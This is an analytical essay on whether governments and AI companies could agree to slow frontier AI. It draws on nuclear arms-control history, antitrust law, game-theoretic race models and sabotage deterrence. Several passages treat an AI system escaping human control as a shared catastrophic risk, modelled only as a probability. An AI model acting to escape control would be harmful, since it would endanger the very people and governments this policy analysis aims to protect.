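Advance warning hardly affects commerce, except that it tells competitors when a new model is coming. Bans on particular military uses, such as letting AI decide to launch nuclear weapons, would cost companies nothing. A rule against letting AI systems design their successors would mostly affect the developers' own research, and inspectors inside the laboratories could enforce it, according to AI Frontiers. A cap protects existing business but gives up much of its growth. A halt is the hardest to separate from commerce because it forbids even the cheap improvements companies constantly make to their products.

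### Companies that agree among themselves

Only governments could negotiate over nuclear missiles, whereas AI companies could in principle agree among themselves to slow down without a treaty. American law makes such an agreement risky, because Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the country's main antitrust statute, forbids competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade.

On 12 September 2026 Amodei published an essay urging AI companies to slow down together. He wrote that the government could help by mediating, or at least by issuing a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations. The leaders of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind responded favourably the same day. Sam Altman of OpenAI said the companies did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption to begin. Six days after the essay, four AI subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, arguing that a slowdown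 would make their subscriptions less valuable (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

The plaintiffs want triple damages and a court order against the alleged agreement. Stan (2026) explains in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that their complaint relies on public statements and press reports, with no leaked emails or inside witnesses. The plaintiffs present Amodei's request for a waiver as proof that the companies knew they were coordinating, and Altman's refusal to wait for one as proof of intent. They don't claim that the safety concerns are fake, and they accept that each company may slow down by itself or ask the government for rules.

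Their evidence looks thin on one point, since publicly agreeing that slower would be safer is not a promise to delay a particular model. But if a court did find such a promise, good motives might not excuse it. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had forbidden its members to compete on price. The society argued that cheap engineering endangered the public, but the court rejected this as a reason to suppress competition. An antitrust expert in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) cites the case to argue that officials may not weigh safety against lost competition.

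Most of the experts surveyed by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce opposed a special antitrust exemption but welcomed guidance, such as letters in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it would challenge a plan. The survey was small and anonymous, and a business lobby chose the participants, but other lawyers also see room within existing law. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, thinks the companies can do more joint safety work than the debate over an exemption suggests. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, worries that fear of investigation may deter even joint testing that plainly benefits the public. Lawfare, which publishes on law and national security, suggests copying the exemption that already lets companies share information about cyberattacks. Shared tests and warnings are much easier to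 defend than an agreed pace of development, which is the part that resembles arms control.

An antitrust waiver that would let companies agree on the pace of AI development has powerful opponents. Senators tried earlier in the year to add a narrow exemption for AI companies to the annual defence bill (Gold 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). But Senator Josh Hawley said in September that there was "no world" in which he would agree to one, and President Trump rejected the calls for regulation. The head of the Federal Trade Commission questioned the companies' sincerity, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. The administration has dismissed the request as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, and Hanley and Rao (2026) call it a ruse in *How to Govern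 the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

It is reasonable to suspect that a joint slowdown would serve the leading AI companies' own interests, because each would save the cost of its next, larger training run. Cartels restrict output for similar reasons. However, an agreement among four American companies would protect them poorly from competitors. The best open Chinese model is only about three months behind on public tests, so the followers would soon catch up unless the limits also applied to them.

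A treaty between governments would avoid most of the antitrust problem. Each government would impose the cap by law, and a company that obeys a law has not conspired with its rivals. The plaintiffs stress that no agency has compelled the companies to slow down. Antitrust law therefore blocks companies from agreeing among themselves to slow down, which would be a way to try out a slowdown before governments commit to one.

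### Chips for Peace

In "Chips for Peace", O'Keefe proposes an exchange for AI like the one in Article IV. Members would commit to regulating frontier AI at home to prevent catastrophes, sharing its benefits with countries that would otherwise miss out, and stopping non-members from undercutting the rules, mainly by refusing them chips and cloud computing. The benefits are meant to compensate members for the burden of regulation, and could include cheap access to frontier models, computing capacity reserved for a country's own use, help with adapting models to local needs, or cash.

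O'Keefe warns that a state might collect its share and then leave, taking chips or model weights with it. Atoms for Peace had this weakness, since a state could keep a reactor it had received. With AI, a supplier can reduce this risk by selling access to a model over the internet. It keeps the weights and can cut off a customer that breaks the rules, which is close to what Article V intended for nuclear explosions. But a benefit that is easier to withdraw is worth less to the recipient, since a government may not want its hospitals and ministries to depend on a service that a foreign power can switch off.

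The offer also has to compete with free models. A country that stays outside can download an open model a few months behind the frontier, so membership is worth only the difference between that model and the best one on sale. A cap would probably shrink that difference, because open models would get closer to a frontier that was advancing more slowly. Access to computing capacity would keep its value better, because computing capacity can't be copied the way a model can.

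Poorer countries may be sceptical because, as O'Keefe acknowledges, some people there feel the IAEA's aid programmes fell short of their promises. He wants the recipients to help design the new ones. Hatz notes the related criticism that control by a club of advanced states can deepen global inequality, as critics say the nuclear system did.

Above all, benefit-sharing does little for the United States and China, the two countries that would give up the most. The NPT rewarded states without nuclear weapons, and O'Keefe's plan likewise rewards states without frontier AI, with the United States and China providing the benefits. O'Keefe leaves open whether China could join, and he expects the plan to work best if private companies do most of the development and governments regulate them in good faith. Such an exchange could bring dozens of other countries into a cap that the United States and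 China had already agreed on, but it gives neither of them much reason to agree to one.

### Voters who would welcome limits

The income lost to a cap would not have been shared equally. O'Keefe points out that most people own too little to live on their investments if AI replaces human labour. Dasdan argues that competition already keeps workers from enjoying the full benefit of higher productivity, because a firm that shortened its hours would fall behind one that expanded its output. European labour laws have only partly counteracted this, and at some expense. Voters who expect to lose their jobs may see slower AI as a gain, even if it lowers national income.

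In a Pew Research Center survey published in April 2025, 64 per cent of American adults thought AI would lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years. Some people also oppose data centres because of the electricity, water and land they use. Data Center Watch, which tracks these disputes, counted $64 billion of American projects that local opposition had blocked or delayed between May 2024 and March 2025. Huamani reports that in September 2026 several Democratic leaders and candidates were calling for sweeping action on AI, while most Republicans stayed close to President Trump's position.

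This gives governments an economic reason to accept limits on AI. They had no such reason with nuclear weapons, which employed people and threatened nobody's job. But the limits that voters want are not quite the ones in the proposed agreements. A cap on training runs would not stop companies from replacing staff with models that already exist, or stop the construction of data centres to serve customers. A limit on the total number of chips would do more to satisfy people who live near data centres, but it would also cost AI companies more than a cap on training runs, since they need chips to sell the models they already have.

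## Whether a lead would be decisive

A government that accepts a cap on AI may give up both income and its chance of a decisive advantage, a lead large and lasting enough to dominate its rivals. If American leaders believe such a lead is within reach, they have the most to lose by stopping. China's leaders may then suspect that any American offer of a cap is a trap to keep them in second place. In *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026), Lonergan, a specialist on US–China competition, quotes President Trump's view that "whoever wins AI wins". China's latest five-year plan calls on the country to seize the "commanding heights" of science and technology.

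Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, set out the case for racing in order to criticise it. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches the best humans at every kind of mental work. Supporters of a race assume that someone can build it soon, that whoever controls it first could take control of everyone else, and that a rival is already racing or soon will. Each country's payoffs then look like this, with higher numbers being better:

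| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States holds back** | 3 each | United States 0, China 4 |
| **United States races** | United States 4, China 0 | 2 each |

Both countries do better if both hold back than if both race, but each gains by racing whatever the other does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum stress that only the order of the numbers matters, but changing them shows how believing that a lead would be decisive affects each country's choice. Suppose that racing alone is worth only 2.5, because a modest lead is worth less than the benefits of mutual restraint. Each country now prefers to hold back if it is confident enough that the other will. That confidence must be at least 80 per cent if being left behind is still worth 0, or at least 50 per cent if being left behind is worth 1.5.

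The prospect of a decisive lead therefore makes an agreement harder in two ways. It increases the temptation to cheat, as in Coe and Vaynman's model, and it makes an honest party demand more certainty about its rival.

### The American monopoly and the Baruch Plan

For four years after Hiroshima, only the United States had nuclear weapons. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, study the attempts made then to put the bomb under international control. The most detailed plan came from a group of experts led by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer in March 1946. They thought inspections alone would not be enough, so they proposed an international authority that would own the world's uranium mines and run every dangerous nuclear plant. It would spread the plants among several countries in a "strategic balance", so that no country would be left with all of them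 if the scheme collapsed. The United States would hand over its bombs at the end of the process.

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress trusted, to present the plan to the United Nations, and Baruch made it tougher. In June 1946 he told the delegates that they faced "a choice between the quick and the dead" (Williams 2005). His version would have abolished the Security Council veto on atomic matters and threatened violators with swift punishment, possibly including atomic attack. It would also have begun with a survey of Soviet resources.

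Zaidi and Dafoe call this order of events a "hidden U.S. veto", because the United States could learn what the Soviet Union had and then leave before giving up anything important. Henry Wallace, Truman's Secretary of Commerce, made the same complaint. He said that the Soviet Union had only two cards to play, its undisclosed research and its undisclosed uranium and thorium, and that Baruch wanted to see both before deciding whether to continue the game.

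The Soviet counterproposal reversed the order. It would have banned atomic weapons, required their destruction within three months, left each country to punish violators under its own laws, and kept the veto. So each side asked the other to give up its advantage first. In December 1946 ten members of the UN's atomic energy commission voted for the American plan. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which was widely understood as a veto.

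The order of the steps was only one of many obstacles to agreement. After August 1945 Stalin was committed to building a bomb, and he opposed foreign inspectors on Soviet soil. The two governments were quarrelling over Poland, Germany and Iran, and many American officials thought they needed the bomb to defend Europe against a larger Soviet army. Zaidi and Dafoe list equal military strength among the changes that might have made agreement possible, but we can't conclude from a single failed negotiation that it would have been enough. Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, said forty years later that Stalin would never have given up his own bomb, and that he understood Truman would not give up his.

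### A monopoly that brought little power

American officials were less interested in a deal because they overestimated their lead. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, described Soviet and American industry as an "oxcart-versus-automobile situation". He also thought the Soviet Union lacked good uranium. One American war plan assumed the monopoly would probably last until 1956, but it ended in August 1949. The scientific advisers Vannevar Bush and James Conant had been much more accurate in 1944, when they warned that other countries could catch up within four years.

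The nuclear monopoly did not enable the United States to dominate the Soviet Union. James Byrnes, the Secretary of State, came to support international control in late 1945 partly because the bomb wasn't helping him in negotiations with Moscow. The United States had only 13 bombs at the end of 1947 and 50 in 1948. Several generals wanted to attack the Soviet Union before it could build its own bomb, and even the pacifist Bertrand Russell argued for threatening war. But the American public was tired of fighting, planners did not know where many Soviet nuclear plants were, and the Red Army could have occupied much of Europe in response.

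This is good evidence that being the only country with a revolutionary weapon doesn't automatically bring dominance, but weaker evidence about what a longer monopoly would bring. By 1959 the United States had thousands of bombs, and a Soviet Union without any would have been in a far worse position than in 1947.

### Parity and the ability to retaliate

By the late 1960s the Soviet Union had so many missiles in silos and submarines that some would survive any American attack. Each side could destroy the other even after being struck first, a condition known as mutual assured destruction. Further weapons added little. Pentagon analysts calculated in the 1960s that 400 one-megaton warheads would destroy about 76 per cent of Soviet industry, and that 800 would destroy about 77 per cent.

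A government that could retaliate after a nuclear attack can accept a limit on its arsenal without fearing defeat by a rival with a slightly larger one. SALT's limits on anti-missile defences helped preserve this ability, because such defences might have let one side attack and then block the retaliation. Exact equality mattered less than the ability to retaliate. China, for example, kept only a few hundred warheads for decades while the superpowers had tens of thousands.

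Mahmood (2026) goes further in *The AI accord leaves weapons out*, arguing that rivals have limited strategic weapons only when they were roughly equal or when one had decided it could not win. The history mostly fits, but the second condition makes the rule hard to disprove. In 1922, for example, Britain gave up its traditional naval superiority and accepted equality with the United States, while Japan accepted about three-fifths of the battleship tonnage allowed to each of them. Britain and Japan both had reason to expect to lose a shipbuilding race against American industry.

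The 1963 test ban is a better counterexample. The United States had about 28,000 warheads at the time and the Soviet Union about 4,000. The ban still allowed underground testing, so it did not force the Americans to give up their lead. Unequal rivals can apparently agree on limits that leave the leader ahead. An agreement to give advance warning of large AI training runs would do that, unlike a halt that let the follower catch up.

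### The case that AI's value is continuous

Zaidi and Dafoe point out that the strategic value of nuclear weapons levels off once a state can retaliate, whereas AI's value has no obvious plateau. It may simply keep rising. A better model helps a country do research, run companies and plan military operations, so a small lead would give only a small advantage. A state would always want more AI, but it could survive being a few months behind.

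The measured gap between the United States and China supports this view. By Epoch AI's measure, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, and the best open-weight models, mostly Chinese, have stayed three to four months behind the best closed ones since late 2025. Neither measure shows the leaders pulling away, although unreleased models could put them further ahead than outsiders can see.

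A follower with nuclear weapons would also be very hard to dominate. If the United States used AI to destroy or intercept 99 per cent of China's roughly 620 warheads, about six would still get through. To do better, it would need new sensors, interceptors and weapons as well as clever software, and that hardware would take time to manufacture.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also question whether the winner of an AI race could completely dominate the losers. If it couldn't, they note, the other countries could resist together and might catch up in time, so losing the race would be much less frightening.

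### The case that a lead could become decisive

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) takes the opposite view, arguing that superintelligence would speed up every kind of military innovation at once. A country might gain "subnuclear dominance", for example through a cyberweapon that could suddenly destroy a rival's power grids and communications but not its nuclear forces. Or it might gain a "strategic monopoly" by removing the rival's ability to retaliate, perhaps by using AI to locate hidden submarines and mobile missile launchers or to make missile defence work.

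Recent progress in hacking is the best evidence for the first kind of dominance. Closed models became much better at it in April 2026, so although open-weight models trail them by only a few months, that could be a long time for a country whose rival has a much better automated hacker. This progress is much weaker evidence for a strategic monopoly, because breaking into computer networks is very different from finding every submarine in an ocean.

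The main argument for a lasting lead is that AI could take over AI research. The leader's models would then build better models, which would do still better research. Whether this makes a small lead grow depends on how quickly the remaining improvements get harder to find.

Suppose that the leader automates its research and needs four months to double the efficiency of its software. The same chips can then do twice as much research. If the next doubling takes f times as much work as the last, it will take

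f ÷ 2

times as long. When f is below 2, each doubling is faster than the one before, and when f is above 2, each is slower. Suppose also that the follower automates its research in the same way, but seven months later. A year after the leader began, their software would have improved by these amounts:

| Work needed for each doubling, compared with the last (f) | Leader's improvement | Follower's improvement | Leader's advantage |
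|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times | 88-fold | 2.5-fold | 35-fold |
| 2 times | 8-fold | 2.4-fold | 3.4-fold |
| 2.4 times | 6-fold | 2.3-fold | 2.6-fold |

The same seven-month lead could therefore be enormous or fairly modest. Even in the first row, the follower would reach any level seven months after the leader. To make its lead last, the leader would have to use its temporary advantage to stop the follower, perhaps by disabling its data centres.

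The progress in the first row also can't continue for long, since the formula gives infinite progress after a little over 13 months. Research depends on experiments that need chips, and better software doesn't manufacture chips. Theft could shorten the lead too, because a follower that copied the leader's latest model would skip months of work.

The record so far fits the continuous view better. But the other view predicts a break only once AI does nearly all the research itself, so a steady gap before that point can't refute it. Governments also act on what they believe a lead is worth. In the 1940s American officials held on to a nuclear monopoly that was worth less than they thought, and governments could make the same mistake with a lead in AI.

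### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that a rival would wait for the leader to win. The rival would be in danger whether the leader controlled superintelligence or lost control of it, so it would have good reason to sabotage the project. It might start with covert cyberattacks that spoil a training run and end with missile strikes on data centres. If every major power expects this, none will attempt an outright bid for dominance. Hendrycks and colleagues call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) and think it already roughly describes relations between the leading AI powers.

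The name copies mutual assured destruction, but the two kinds of deterrence work differently:

| | Nuclear deterrence | Deterrence by sabotage |
|---|---|---|
| What sets off the response | A nuclear attack | A judgement that a rival is close to dominance |
| When the response comes | After the attack | Before the project succeeds |
| What has to stay vulnerable | Cities and industry | Data centres and the projects inside them |
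| What the response does | Destroys the attacker's society | Disables or delays the project |

The trigger for an attack is a serious weakness, because an AI project crosses no line as unmistakable as a nuclear explosion. A training run ten times the size of Grok 4's would take roughly 200 days at a site with the power of New Carlisle, which might give a rival time to notice and respond. But automated research could consist of thousands of smaller jobs on chips that also serve customers, and a rival might then wait too long or attack an ordinary business.

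Sabotage may also only cause a delay. Stuxnet, a computer worm widely attributed to the United States and Israel, damaged about 1,000 centrifuges at Iran's Natanz plant around the end of 2009, but Iran replaced them within months. An AI company could recover even faster if it had safe copies of its model weights and could rent other chips.

The threat would give the leader a reason to protect its computers against hackers, bury its data centres and spread its training across many sites. If these defences stopped everything except missiles, the rival would have to choose between starting a war and doing nothing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think that carefully designed deterrence might be a reasonable alternative to racing, but that MAIM would be unstable if missile strikes were the only threat left. The leader might not believe that a rival would bomb a data centre in a country with thousands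 of nuclear weapons. If the leader was wrong, the strike could start the great-power war that deterrence was meant to prevent.

Hendrycks and colleagues recognise that this kind of deterrence has to be maintained, and recommend that states communicate in advance how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities and allow some transparency into them. These measures would lower the risk of a mistaken attack and reduce the deaths from a deliberate one. But they are also forms of coordination, and Iran's response to the 2025 bombing suggests that a state may not want to let a rival see inside a data centre the rival is threatening to destroy.

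Sabotage could still support an agreement. A government that expects its rivals to sabotage any bid for dominance has less to lose by accepting a cap, and one that fears cheating could respond with sabotage instead of joining the race. Sabotage would be a poor substitute for verification, because a state needs much of the same information to decide when to attack.

### What Trump and Xi agreed

In September 2026 Xi Jinping made a state visit to Washington. The White House and China's State Council then published almost identical statements about AI, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes. The two countries agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange in November, and to set up a communication channel for AI incidents. *Urgent* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, gives the same terms. The American statement uses the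 term "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI in general. The governments also promised to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

Lonergan says American officials had proposed such a system shortly before the visit, when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng. She calls the result a confidence-building measure, a voluntary step that helps rivals avoid misunderstandings. It doesn't restrict either country's AI, and it has no verification or enforcement. It is even weaker than advance warning, because neither government has to announce a training run.

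The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, while Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The next day Bessent said the two had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This extends a 2024 agreement to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Like the 1963 test ban, the new rule doesn't reduce the leading country's advantage. Bessent said it had "nothing to do with competition", which probably made it easier to accept.

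### Whether Washington wants a larger lead first

In a newspaper column, Mahmood claims that American policymakers want to extend their lead by up to two years before they negotiate an AI agreement. He puts the present lead at six to twelve months. He says that closing gaps in US export controls might convince China that a deal now would be better than a more unequal one later. But he names no official or document that makes a longer lead a condition for talks.

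Bessent's public position is more limited. He says American laboratories need to keep their lead because it is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department moved to further restrict China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese customers rent in foreign data centres. The administration wants to stay ahead, but it has pursued talks while tightening the controls. The evidence does not show that it is waiting for a two-year lead.

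Waiting would be risky in any case. Chinese models have stayed within months of American ones despite four years of export controls. Tighter controls might widen the gap, because China makes so few advanced chips. But if the effective size of training runs kept growing 14-fold a year, it would grow almost 200-fold during a two-year wait. By the time the United States had its stronger bargaining position, both countries might have built the models that an agreement was supposed to prevent.

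### Would China use an agreement to catch up?

Opponents of an agreement worry that China would use it to close the gap. A common cap would slow the leader first, because the follower could keep growing until it reached the same limit. Developers at the cap would progress at about 0.39 of their usual speed. If China kept its normal speed, it would close a seven-month gap in

7 ÷ (1 − 0.39) ≈ 11.5 months

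Chinese negotiators might also try to learn American methods through inspections and technical exchanges. Stalin likewise treated scientific exchange as a way to extract American knowledge, and Zaidi and Dafoe find that even the published American account of the bomb project helped Soviet scientists. Some American officials worried that negotiations would slow their own programme and let the Soviet Union catch up, which it eventually did without an agreement.

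The best answer is that a cap on training runs would not remove the main source of the American lead. The United States has about seven times as much AI compute as China. At 14-fold growth a year, a sevenfold advantage in compute is worth

12 × ln(7) ÷ ln(14) ≈ 9 months

of progress. This is close to the lead that Epoch AI measures. If the agreement collapsed, the United States would still have more chips and could rebuild a lead, although its new training runs would take months. A treaty that also limited chips would have to settle how much of that advantage each side could keep.

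How much losing seven months matters also depends on whether the lead is decisive. If AI's benefits grow steadily with capability, the United States gives up a modest advantage in return for China's restraint. If a short lead could bring lasting dominance, the United States gives up much more, but continuing the race is also more dangerous. China would then have every reason to steal the leading model or sabotage the project before the United States secured that dominance, rather than peacefully accept second place.

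China also worries about being cheated, since a chip register would reveal its compute to the United States. If the United States demanded the register first and promised to limit its own training later, it would repeat the mistake that Wallace saw in the Baruch Plan. The two governments could instead exchange registers on the same day and begin observing the cap together, so that neither would have to disclose its compute before the other had committed.

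## A danger shared by the builder, and how widely it is believed

A nuclear bomb mainly threatens other countries, but an AI system that escaped human control could harm the country that built it as well as its rivals. A government that thinks this is likely enough has a reason to stop development even when nobody could punish it for continuing.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use this danger to revise their table of the AI race, in which racing alone was worth 4 to a country and mutual restraint was worth 3. They raise the value of mutual restraint to 5 because cooperation lowers the risk of war and of losing control. Neither country then gains by racing while the other holds back. But the table doesn't show how likely a disaster has to be to justify this change.

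### The break-even chance of disaster

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a 2026 essay by a philosophy teacher, has a model in which the builder shares the danger. A country gains W if it builds a superintelligence and keeps control of it, and loses W if its rival does so. If the builder loses control, which happens with probability q, both countries lose D. If neither country builds one, nothing changes. If both race, each has an even chance of finishing first.

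Suppose W is 10 and D is 90. The table gives the average payoff to the United States, and China's payoffs mirror it.

| | China holds back (q = 5%) | China races (q = 5%) | China holds back (q = 20%) | China races (q = 20%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **United States holds back** | 0 | −14 | 0 | −26 |
| **United States races** | 5 | −4.5 | −10 | −18 |

At 5 per cent, the United States does better by racing whatever China does, although both countries would be better off if neither raced. This is a prisoner's dilemma. At 20 per cent, racing alone brings an average loss of 10, so a government that expects its rival to hold back will hold back too. Game theorists call this a stag hunt or trust dilemma. The change comes at

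q = W ÷ (W + D)

which is 10 per cent here. It would be 50 per cent if a disaster were only as bad as winning is good, and 1 per cent if it were 99 times as bad.

Even at 20 per cent, the United States would lose more by holding back while China raced than by racing too. It therefore needs some confidence in China. The chance that China holds back has to be at least

(1 − q)W ÷ qD

or 90 per cent when q is 11 per cent, 44 per cent when q is 20 per cent, and 11 per cent when q is 50 per cent. So the more dangerous AI is, the less assurance each side needs about the other. Fear of defeat works the other way. If losing the race cost 30 instead of 10, the United States would need 62 per cent confidence at the 20 per cent risk, rather than 44.

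Each government acts on its own estimate of q, so the less worried one decides the outcome for both. If the United States thinks the risk is 20 per cent and China thinks it is 5 per cent, China will race whatever the United States does, and the best American reply is to race as well.

The essay responds to the commentator Hunter Ash, who argues that building advanced AI and "firing" it are the same act. A nuclear power can keep its bombs unused and retaliate if someone attacks. A country that has stopped developing AI has nothing to retaliate with if its rival secretly succeeds. Ash concludes that restraint makes sense only if the chance of disaster is well above 50 per cent. By the formula, this figure is far too high for anyone who thinks extinction is much worse than winning is good. But Ash has found a real difference from nuclear deterrence. In this model, a government that wrongly believes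 it has solved the problem of control has no reason to hold back.

### Slowing down needs less danger than stopping

The essay compares building superintelligence with not building it at all. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, assume that one of two countries will certainly build AGI, and ask whether each will hurry at the expense of safety. Mutual restraint is stable if

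c > (0.5 − x)(A − B)

where A is the value of finishing first, B the value of finishing second, and x the chance that a careful country still beats a hasty one. The cost c falls on both countries if either hurries. If A is 10, B is 2 and x is 0.3, c has to exceed only 1.6. A country that slows down gives up part of its chance of winning, whereas one that stops gives up the whole prize. A danger too small to justify a halt might therefore justify a cap on training runs.

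*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) adds a gap between the two countries. In its model, racing carries a 15 per cent chance of disaster, and a country that pauses may still win later and safely. If the countries are evenly matched, the winner takes all, and there is little uncertainty about what it takes to win, the model's formulas make a mutual pause stable once a disaster is 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. If a disaster is more than 8.9 times as bad as winning is good, each country would pause even if the other raced.

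If one country is well ahead, however, in some cases the leader prefers to stop and the follower prefers to race, because the leader's pause is the follower's best chance to overtake. An agreement would then have to offer the follower something besides safety.

### Why rivals cut safety

These models treat the chance of disaster as given, but competition can increase it. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), *Racing to the Precipice*, each team has a random level of skill and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus safety wins. Its AI then causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. If nobody knows how skilled any team is, each chooses

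s = μ ÷ (e × n)

up to a maximum of 1. Here n is the number of teams and μ is how much skill matters compared with cutting corners. Enmity, e, runs from 0 for a team that doesn't mind losing to 1 for a team that finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

If μ is 1, two bitter rivals choose a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. With five such teams, the chance is 80 per cent. If the two rivals mind losing only half as much, they take every precaution and the risk disappears.

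When the two bitter rivals learn how skilled they both are, the risk rises from 50 to 67 per cent, because a leader with a competitor close behind cuts safety to stay ahead. This is a reason to worry about an agreement on advance warning. But the model assumes that even the smallest lead wins. If a small lead only improved the odds of winning, openness might reduce the danger, since rivals who found they were far apart would compete less.

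Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, find that a close race can be more or less dangerous than an uneven one. When hostility is moderate, or the laggard is far behind, the laggard gambles on an unsafe technology only if it catches up. But a very hostile laggard that is only somewhat behind will cut corners on safety to win, and the shared risk falls if it catches up. China, which is an average of seven months behind the United States, may be in the second situation. If so, export controls that pushed it a little further back could make both countries less safe.

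In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), 338 people played a simple race in pairs. Players could move forward one step safely or 1.5 steps unsafely. The unsafe choice paid more immediately but raised that player's own chance of a setback at the end, to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent. Players chose the unsafe option about as often when the maximum was 90 per cent as when it was 60. They were more likely to choose it after their opponent had, or when they were falling behind.

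The last two findings come from an exploratory analysis that the researchers ran after their planned comparisons found no effect. A game for small sums is also weak evidence about how a government would treat a risk of extinction. The experiment is still relevant because the person who took the risk was also in danger from it, and this did not stop people from racing.

Companies may need a surprisingly large danger before they slow down for their own sake. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms that risk disaster whenever the leader gets ahead of safety research. When the risk is low, the firms race. When it is high, they keep pace with safety research. In between, either outcome can last. For the two firms together, keeping pace is worth more than racing only if the yearly rate of disaster from racing is above

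(1 − g)(α − β)

where g is the speed of safety research as a share of the fastest possible development, and α − β is how fast profits grow when both firms race. If profits would grow by 10 per cent a year and safety research moves at half speed, the firms would accept a risk of up to about 5 per cent a year. They accept so much because, in the model, a disaster matters to them only by ending their profits. Restraint is also harder to sustain when firms can hide their newest models, since a cheat can build a bigger lead before its rival responds.

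### Does a race to superintelligence defeat itself?

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman accept that superintelligence would bring a decisive advantage, which is the main assumption behind the case for racing, and argue that this advantage makes racing a mistake. A rival that expects to lose everything has good reason to attack before the project is finished. If the builder avoids a war, it has to control a system that could defeat a superpower's armed forces. An advantage that large would probably require a sudden leap in capability, which would leave little time to learn how to control the system. If the builder keeps control, the few people who run the system could overpower their own government. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to become a war.

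This is a good reply to people who want to race because they expect a sudden, decisive leap. It is weaker against people who expect AI's military value to grow gradually, since they see less to gain from racing but also less danger in it.

A state that fears superintelligence may still build it. Katzke and Futerman give the example of American leaders who see a 10 per cent chance of losing control if they build superintelligence, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build it if they don't. If these leaders consider Chinese dominance as bad as extinction, they will build it. To change their minds, an agreement would have to bring the chance of a Chinese project below 10 per cent. Katzke and Futerman think verification could do this, because a superintelligence project would be easy to tell from civilian AI. That seems optimistic, because training a model can look much like running one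 for customers.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, doubts that fear of AI would produce a treaty. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes his argument that governments convinced enough to worry about safety would also realise that economic and military predominance was at stake. The break-even formula partly supports him, because if W and D both double, the break-even chance of disaster stays the same. Greater belief in AI's power therefore helps an agreement only if it raises governments' estimate of the danger by more than their estimate of the prize.

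### The wartime check on the atmosphere

The first atomic bomb seemed to pose a danger of this kind. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller told colleagues at a meeting in Berkeley that a nuclear explosion might ignite the nitrogen in the air or the hydrogen in the oceans and kill everyone. Arthur Compton, one of the bomb project's leaders, later said it would be better to accept Nazi slavery "than to run the chance of drawing the final curtain on mankind". The writer Pearl Buck, who interviewed him in 1959, reported that he would have stopped the project if the chance had been above about three in a million.

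Teller's colleagues found mistakes in his calculation, and later work showed that a nuclear reaction in the air would lose heat faster than it could produce it. Some physicists kept worrying until the first test in July 1945.

If the answer had been different, neither the United States nor Germany would have gained anything by finishing first. German physicists could also have checked the result without trusting the Americans, because it depended only on physics. Nobody can do a comparable calculation for AI. Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the risk of disaster at 10 per cent or more, over 30,000 times Compton's reported limit, and their companies are still building AI. Their figures are personal judgements, so a government that dislikes the conclusion can easily dismiss them.

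The 1963 test ban is a better example of states agreeing to stop doing something that harmed them. Nuclear tests in the atmosphere spread radioactive fallout over the testing country's own people as well as everyone else. Underground tests remained legal, and most of their fallout stayed in the ground. The shared danger was enough to bring about this narrow ban, but the arms race continued.

### What Hiroshima demonstrated

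Governments began negotiating over nuclear weapons only after the world had seen what one could do. Hatz finds that several critics of an "IAEA for AI" make this point and contrast the response to Hiroshima with the lack of agreement about AI's risks.

Yet showing that a technology can destroy an enemy does not show that it can destroy its owner. Hiroshima demonstrated the bomb's value as well as its horror, and it made Stalin more determined to have one. The test ban came 18 years later, after the Cuban missile crisis had brought both superpowers close to a war that would have devastated them.

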